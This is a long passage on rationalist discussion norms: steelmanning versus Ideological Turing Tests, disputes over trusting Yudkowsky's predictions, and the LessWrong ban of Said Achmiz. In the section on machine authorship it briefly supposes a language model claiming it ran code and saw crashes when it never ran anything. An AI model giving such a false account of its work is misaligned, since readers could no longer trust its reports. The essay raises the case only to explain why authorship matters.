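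He is harsher about "charity", because people use the word both for being friendly and for judging others' views accurately. Someone can be friendly while reporting a foolish view exactly as its holder stated it. He also observes that anyone whose conclusion sounds absurd can reply "you're being uncharitable" and claim that the critic must have misread it. But he admits that the vagueness may be useful, because it lets people drop a false view by saying they had meant something more sensible all along. One commenter on *Better Disagreement* deliberately offered opponents a better reading of their own words so that they could back down without embarrassment. This may be kind and may even persuade them, but it leaves a false record of what they thought.

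Zack Davis replied to Bensinger in 2024 with *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*. Davis usually wants to learn about the world rather than how someone else sees it. He says he couldn't pass an ITT for believers in extrasensory perception, and he accepts this because he has little time and already has strong reasons to doubt them. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass an ITT for his views, since that would make it harder for them to tell him about his mistakes. He says anyone who wants the right answer repairs arguments, just as programmers routinely modify a colleague's suggestion before accepting it, without having a special name for the practice. He would mainly ask for an ITT when he suspected someone of deliberately misrepresenting him, though he agrees that it also helps when a supposed steelman is worse than the original argument.

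In a later comment on his own post, Davis complained that the community had reversed itself between 2008 and 2017 on the authority of two people. He was thinking of a Facebook thread in which Yudkowsky reminded readers that "Eliezer and Holden" were both on record against steelmanning people. That appeal to names is odd given Yudkowsky's own essay "Argument Screens Off Authority". But Yudkowsky also gave reasons in the thread, which Bensinger quotes. He argued that if the other person might have a good argument, you should learn what it is, and if they don't have one, it is false to pretend that they do.

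Davis and Bensinger mostly answer different questions. A commenter on Davis's post suggested that steelmanning is best for positions and the ITT for people one wants to persuade or work with. Another asked how anyone could steelman ideas without first understanding them. That is a good objection when the critic is trying to repair a particular person's argument, but the critic can look for the best case for releasing the model without knowing why the researcher favors it.

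Bad arguments are also worth answering as people actually make them. The economics site Econlib summarizes Caplan as saying that an argument isn't a straw man if your opponent is making it. If many readers believe that 200 clean tests prove a model safe, someone should explain why this is wrong, even if there is a better case for releasing the model.

### Choosing between them

AI systems now get requests for both skills. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to "provide the best case for most viewpoints if asked to do so", which is close to steelmanning. The same passage asks for balanced information on political questions, neutral terminology, and conduct that people across the political spectrum would rightly see as fair. It doesn't ask that people who hold a view recognize Claude's version of it, as the ideological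 Turing test would require, and the best case for a view can differ a lot from people's reasons for holding it. Anthropic also says that a persuasive essay written on request is not a lie even if it doesn't reflect Claude's considered views, and that Claude might add a caveat mentioning this.

People arguing on their own behalf can steelman a position, using good arguments from any source, to find out whether it is true. If they want to understand or persuade someone, they can first try to pass that person's Ideological Turing Test by stating the person's view as its holder would and accepting corrections.

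In either case, the critic should say openly when the repaired argument is their own. One commenter on *Better Disagreement* recommended crediting improvements to someone famous, accurately or not, so that opponents would take them better. False credit misleads the opponent about the argument's source, and others may blame the famous person for its faults. The critic can avoid both problems by telling the researcher, "I think you rely mainly on the earlier model's record. Is that right? There is also a case based on random testing, which is mine, and I think it fails for a different reason."

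## How AI-safety discussion uses and disputes the norms

People on LessWrong cite the norms by name, and the moderators consider them when running the site. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), Oliver Habryka, the head administrator, describes a community that will discuss a claim largely regardless of what it implies about anyone's status or blame. He calls this "decoupling" and considers it crucial to how the site develops ideas. Rob Bensinger and Duncan Sabien, both well known there, have each published a list of rules for good discussion.

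Citations and rules show that people know the norms, but no published study appears to measure whether the norms change how people argue or what they believe. Yudkowsky has his own doubts, and Zack Davis quotes him in *"Rationalist Discourse" Is Like "Physicist Motors"* (2023) as lamenting that most readers missed his deeper principles and picked up "a vague spirit of how to reason and argue".

Several of the sharpest disputes over the norms have been about how far to trust Yudkowsky himself.

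### May you cite a thinker's record?

In 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay known as "Death with Dignity", which put humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI at close to zero. It contained little new argument but alarmed many readers. The AI-governance researcher Ben Garfinkel thought they were alarmed mainly because Yudkowsky held this view. He reasoned that if people were adopting a conclusion out of trust in someone, they should know how that person's earlier predictions had turned out. He worried that exaggerated fear would make people anxious and lead them to neglect other risks.

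In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel recommends reading Yudkowsky's arguments but giving his risk estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who has studied the subject for a long time. He gives six examples, which he calls cherry-picked:

- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would wipe out humanity by default.
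- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI beyond human level, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he expected a few programmers with little computing power to set off an abrupt takeover by AI. He thought economic output might then grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week.
- By the early 2010s he treated his arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive, although Garfinkel saw important gaps in them.
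- In 2016 he relied on "coherence arguments", which infer how advanced AI will behave from theorems about consistent preferences. Garfinkel thinks later critics showed that these imply little.
- He had never, as far as Garfinkel knew, publicly taken this record into account.

The selection was criticized immediately. A reader asked under the LessWrong link to the post why anyone would publish examples they knew to be cherry-picked. The objection is sound, but selected examples can still be weak evidence. Suppose a critic could find six embarrassing predictions in the collected writings of 95% of overconfident forecasters and 60% of well-calibrated ones. Finding six would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which would raise a reader's confidence that the forecaster is overconfident from 50% to 61%. Six failures in a random sample would be much stronger evidence.

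Another critic compared the nanotechnology prediction to a bad high-school essay. On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Someone replied that disavowing a prediction doesn't remove it from a track record. That is right, but a forecaster who has visibly learned from a mistake is less likely to repeat it. The same critic pointed out that Yudkowsky still holds the views in the disputed examples, so he can hardly be expected to call them errors.

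One objection came from an AI-safety researcher who agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident. He argued that a mixed record is to be expected from someone breaking new ground, and that people defer mainly to learn which ideas to take seriously, so exact probabilities matter little. He imagined a project whose value depends on a few claims that Yudkowsky considers 90% likely and he himself considers 10% likely. If a funder halves Yudkowsky's confidence and gives it 30% of the weight, the combined probability is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205. That is about double the 10% the funder would use if they ignored Yudkowsky, and a factor of two rarely decides a grant in such an uncertain field.

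A second researcher replied that the probabilities can matter a great deal. Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone secures humanity's future only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. This possibility cuts the value of the work by a factor of 10,000 for someone who accepts a 99.99% chance of death from AI, but by less than half for someone who puts the chance below 50%. Garfinkel's question therefore matters most to people choosing between causes, and less to researchers looking for ideas.

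Garfinkel later posted corrections. He conceded that he hadn't adequately supported his main claim about how much to defer, and that he should have either defended it or presented the examples only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He also said he should have explained that he chose the examples that came to mind after reading old papers and mailing lists, and that he would have added caveats to the coherence example or dropped it. But he still thought the record suggested a bias toward dramatic, overconfident predictions. He also rejected the comparison with a school essay, because few students spend years of their careers trying to avert the disaster they predict.

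Garfinkel's evidence is meant for people who have adopted Yudkowsky's number without being able to reconstruct it. It doesn't bear on whether Yudkowsky's current arguments are sound, and Garfinkel said he was mostly not engaging with them.

### Must the refutation come before the attack?

In August 2023 a blogger called Omnizoid published a harsher post, "Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong". It opened with a long attack on Yudkowsky's reliability and influence, then argued that he was wrong about consciousness, decision theory and animal minds.

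One charge was about philosophical zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to people but without consciousness. Yudkowsky had written as if anyone who thinks zombies are possible must also think that consciousness has no effects. David Chalmers, a leading defender of the zombie argument, had commented under Yudkowsky's essay that he thought zombies were possible but did not accept that conclusion. Yudkowsky told Omnizoid he had meant that philosophers were confused about what the thought experiment shows, not that they openly drew the conclusion.

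He declined to answer most of the rest. He said Omnizoid had violated basic rules of "epistemic conduct" by attacking him before supporting the attacks, and that critics who must attack a person should first present the points that justify it.

Davis disagreed in *Contra Yudkowsky on Epistemic Conduct for Author Criticism* (2023). He thinks refuting people's claims before criticizing them is good writing advice, because it keeps a discussion of stamps, for example, from turning into a discussion of the people arguing about stamps. But he argues that Omnizoid's subject was Yudkowsky's reliability, so criticizing Yudkowsky first was simply stating the thesis first, as writers commonly do. Yudkowsky did the same in his 2007 post "Beware of Stephen J. Gould", which warned readers not to trust the biologist and then described his errors.

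*Actually, "personal attacks after object-level arguments" is a pretty good rule* (2023) defends Yudkowsky's position. A commenter under Davis's post supported the rule on the practical ground that more people read the beginning of an article than the end, so an opening attack reaches many who never see the evidence. Another suggested that a writer who opens with the person may have judged the person before the argument. A third commenter disagreed, arguing that a thesis stated early is easier to understand and therefore easier to criticize.

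Davis is right that this rule is not a law of reasoning. Someone who multiplies likelihood ratios gets the same answer in any order. The order matters because readers stop halfway or let a first impression affect how they judge the rest. Those are good reasons for a forum to adopt the rule, but they don't show that a critic who breaks it is wrong about the author.

### Does it matter who criticizes?

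In July 2025 Davis applied screening off to blog comments in the essay "Critic Contributions Are Logically Irrelevant". Some LessWrong members had complained about commenters who criticize posts but seldom write any. Davis replied that a critical comment is valuable if it alerts readers to a real flaw, whoever wrote it.

He gave one of his own mistakes as an example. He had implied that the continuous functions on the real line form a normed space under the uniform norm, which measures a function's size by the largest absolute value it approaches. A norm must be finite, but a function such as *f(x) = x* grows without limit. A commenter pointed this out, and the correction would have been equally valid from someone with no schooling.

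As an exception, Davis allowed readers who aren't sure whether a comment is right to fall back on an author-based prior, which is what they expect of a text given who wrote it. Suppose one commenter's mathematical corrections are right 90% of the time and another's 30%. A reader skims a correction and finds it plausible, as they would 90% of right corrections and 40% of wrong ones. The reader should be 95% confident in the correction if it came from the first commenter and 49% if it came from the second. If the reader instead works through the proof and finds evidence for the correction with a likelihood ratio of 100, the commenter's identity hardly matters, because the figures become 99.9% and 98%.

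Habryka replied that most criticism on LessWrong isn't like a mathematical correction. When the subject is vague, a critical comment invites the author into a long exchange, whose value depends on how reasonable the critic is. Criticism is often easier to produce than good original work, and its quality is harder to judge, so someone who has done good original work has given others much better evidence of being worth an hour's conversation.

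These positions are compatible because Davis describes what a comment is worth to someone who has evaluated it, while Habryka describes how to decide whether to spend time evaluating it. But Habryka's argument doesn't require the original work to be posts on LessWrong. One commenter asked why people couldn't judge critics by their other criticisms, and a good record of those would seem to be the most direct evidence.

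### The ban on Said Achmiz

Davis later acknowledged, in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (2026), that he had written the July essay partly to answer complaints about Said Achmiz, a longtime member known for demanding definitions and examples. In August 2025 Habryka banned Achmiz for three years. Habryka wrote that he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year for about seven years trying to change how Achmiz commented.

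Habryka objected to a pattern in Achmiz's comments that no single comment would reveal. Achmiz would ask a question that seemed to imply negligence, dismiss the answer as inadequate, and then deny having implied any judgment. Habryka estimated that an acceptable answer takes about five times as long to write as the criticism. The critic can leave at any point, while the author feels obliged to continue, so a persistent critic can exhaust almost any author, however good the work is.

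He also thought that veiled aggression deserves a heavier penalty than open aggression because it is harder to catch. A penalty deters offenders only if it exceeds their gain divided by their chance of getting caught, so if that chance is one in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain. The arithmetic is correct, but moderators are also more likely to see aggression where it doesn't exist when they are judging subtext, and a heavier penalty makes those mistakes worse.

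Moderators had tried milder measures. In 2023 they limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months. They also encouraged authors to use a tool for banning individual commenters from their own posts, but according to Habryka, Achmiz called for people to censure authors who used it.

Davis, a friend of Achmiz's, published an 18,000-word rebuttal in May 2026. He complained that Habryka had described Achmiz's criticisms without asking whether they were correct. In one thread, an author claimed that his post about yeast would let a reader make hard cider from apples. Achmiz cited cider-making instructions according to which naive methods give poor results. Habryka offered this as an example of insinuation, but didn't say whether Achmiz was right about cider. He also wrote that Achmiz had refused to do much mental work in that thread, although at the time he had called a 750-word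 comment by Achmiz there "a great comment".

Davis then checked Habryka's claim that Achmiz had discouraged many authors, including the bloggers Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich, from using the site. Alexander told Davis that he had "no direct opinion" of Achmiz and couldn't recall any personal experience with him. Falkovich had written in 2018 that his negative impression had turned entirely positive once he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose. Habryka replied that he remembered conversations with both men, and Alexander said he trusted Habryka's memory of theirs. Davis also reported evidence against his own side, namely that Sabien had withheld a post because of Achmiz and that another prominent author thought it would be good if Achmiz left.

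Davis's friendship with Achmiz matters mainly to the question of what Davis might have left out, since readers can check the public comments themselves. His findings make Habryka's list of discouraged authors unreliable, but Habryka says he would have made the same decision without any complaints from prominent authors.

Davis proposed leaving the matter to individual authors instead, eight of whom had already banned Achmiz from their posts. Habryka thought authors couldn't just ignore Achmiz, because readers would take silence for an admission. He quoted Achmiz's 2020 statement that an author who doesn't answer a simple request for clarification "should be interpreted as ignorant". Davis pointed to a later comment in which Achmiz told people to ignore and downvote him if they thought a reply would be unproductive.

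Davis also defended treating silence as evidence that an author has no answer, since people who can't answer are less likely to do so. That is true, but silence may be weak evidence. If authors with no answer stay silent 90% of the time and busy authors with a good answer stay silent 60% of the time, silence is only 1.5 times as likely from an author with no answer.

The LessWrong user Vaniver, a board member of the organization that runs the site, defended the moderators by saying that they could see what Achmiz and Davis meant, while Achmiz and Davis rarely understood criticism of themselves. He compared the moderators' understanding to passing an Ideological Turing Test. Davis answered that a professor of comparative religion might describe Islam better than most atheists could, but this wouldn't make atheism false. Vaniver's claim, if correct, is a reason to expect good judgment from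 the moderators, but it doesn't answer Davis's objections to the ban.

### Does it matter that a machine wrote it?

In his July 2025 essay, Davis extended the argument to machines. If a language model had written the correction about normed spaces, the website would have stored the same characters and readers would have learned the same thing. The correction would still be correct even if a program had produced it by picking characters at random. Nobody should let such a program post, though, because with 95 characters to choose from, it would produce a given 100-character comment only about once in 10^198 attempts.

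Judging an argument without considering who made it works for a proof, because the reader can check every step, but it doesn't work for a report. For example, a comment under a post on AI training might say, "I ran your code three times and it crashed each time." From a person with a reputation for honesty, this is good evidence of a fault. A language model could write the same sentence without running anything, and then it would be evidence of nothing, because most of the comment's value comes from someone having run the code. An AI agent that did run the code could show this by attaching the logs.

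Machine authorship also affects what readers can infer from a text's style before they check its claims. Suppose people write a polished, well-referenced comment for 60% of the correct points they make and 20% of the incorrect ones. Polish then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If a model writes equally polished comments whether it is right or wrong, the ratio is 1, and polish tells a reader nothing about whether the comment is correct. Readers who haven't checked a text therefore have good reason to want to know whether a machine wrote it.

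Davis noted that most blog administrators in mid-2025 still wouldn't let language models comment. Their refusal reflected an expectation about the author, based on the models of the time, and that expectation needs revising as models change.

### Do motives count?

A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky* quotes Yudkowsky's rule that people should first discuss an idea as though it had fallen from the sky on a USB stick, and only afterward speculate about why anyone believes it. He followed this rule in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, where he argued at length against "modest epistemology", a doctrine that discourages people from trusting their own judgment over that of experts. He attributed the doctrine's popularity partly to anxieties about status, but only after making that case. If he is right about the anxieties, the doctrine's popularity is weaker evidence for it, but his case against it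 still depends on the arguments in the earlier chapters.

Suspicions about motive are most useful when someone can test them. For example, when Yudkowsky wondered whether fake accounts had upvoted Omnizoid's post, Omnizoid invited the moderators to check and offered to bet, at odds of 19 to 1, that they wouldn't find many newly created accounts.

In the Achmiz dispute, both sides speculated about motives that are harder to test. Habryka thought Achmiz was either deeply oblivious or, more likely, strategically concealing his judgments. Davis thought the moderators were protecting the feelings and reputations of their own circle. He said he was less confident of this than of his other claims and put it after his detailed objections, as Yudkowsky recommends.

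Habryka and Davis also drew opposite conclusions from Habryka's personal stake. Habryka had considered appointing a panel of impartial judges but decided against it, partly because panel members seldom have much to lose. He wrote that his own salary and reputation depend on how well LessWrong does. Davis emphasized Habryka's interest in saving his own time. After the ban, a user posted a question about which top authors Achmiz had driven away, and Habryka removed it from the site's listings and turned it into a comment under his announcement. He explained that allowing many such posts would take him another hundred hours or more, "which I do not want to do".

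Both points are evidence about Habryka. His income depends on the site, which gives him a reason to study the case carefully, but he is also tired of arguing, which gives him a reason to prefer an outcome that ends the argument. Readers who have to take his word about private conversations with authors should consider both. But neither his salary nor his fatigue shows whether Achmiz's questions were fair, and readers can still judge that from the threads.
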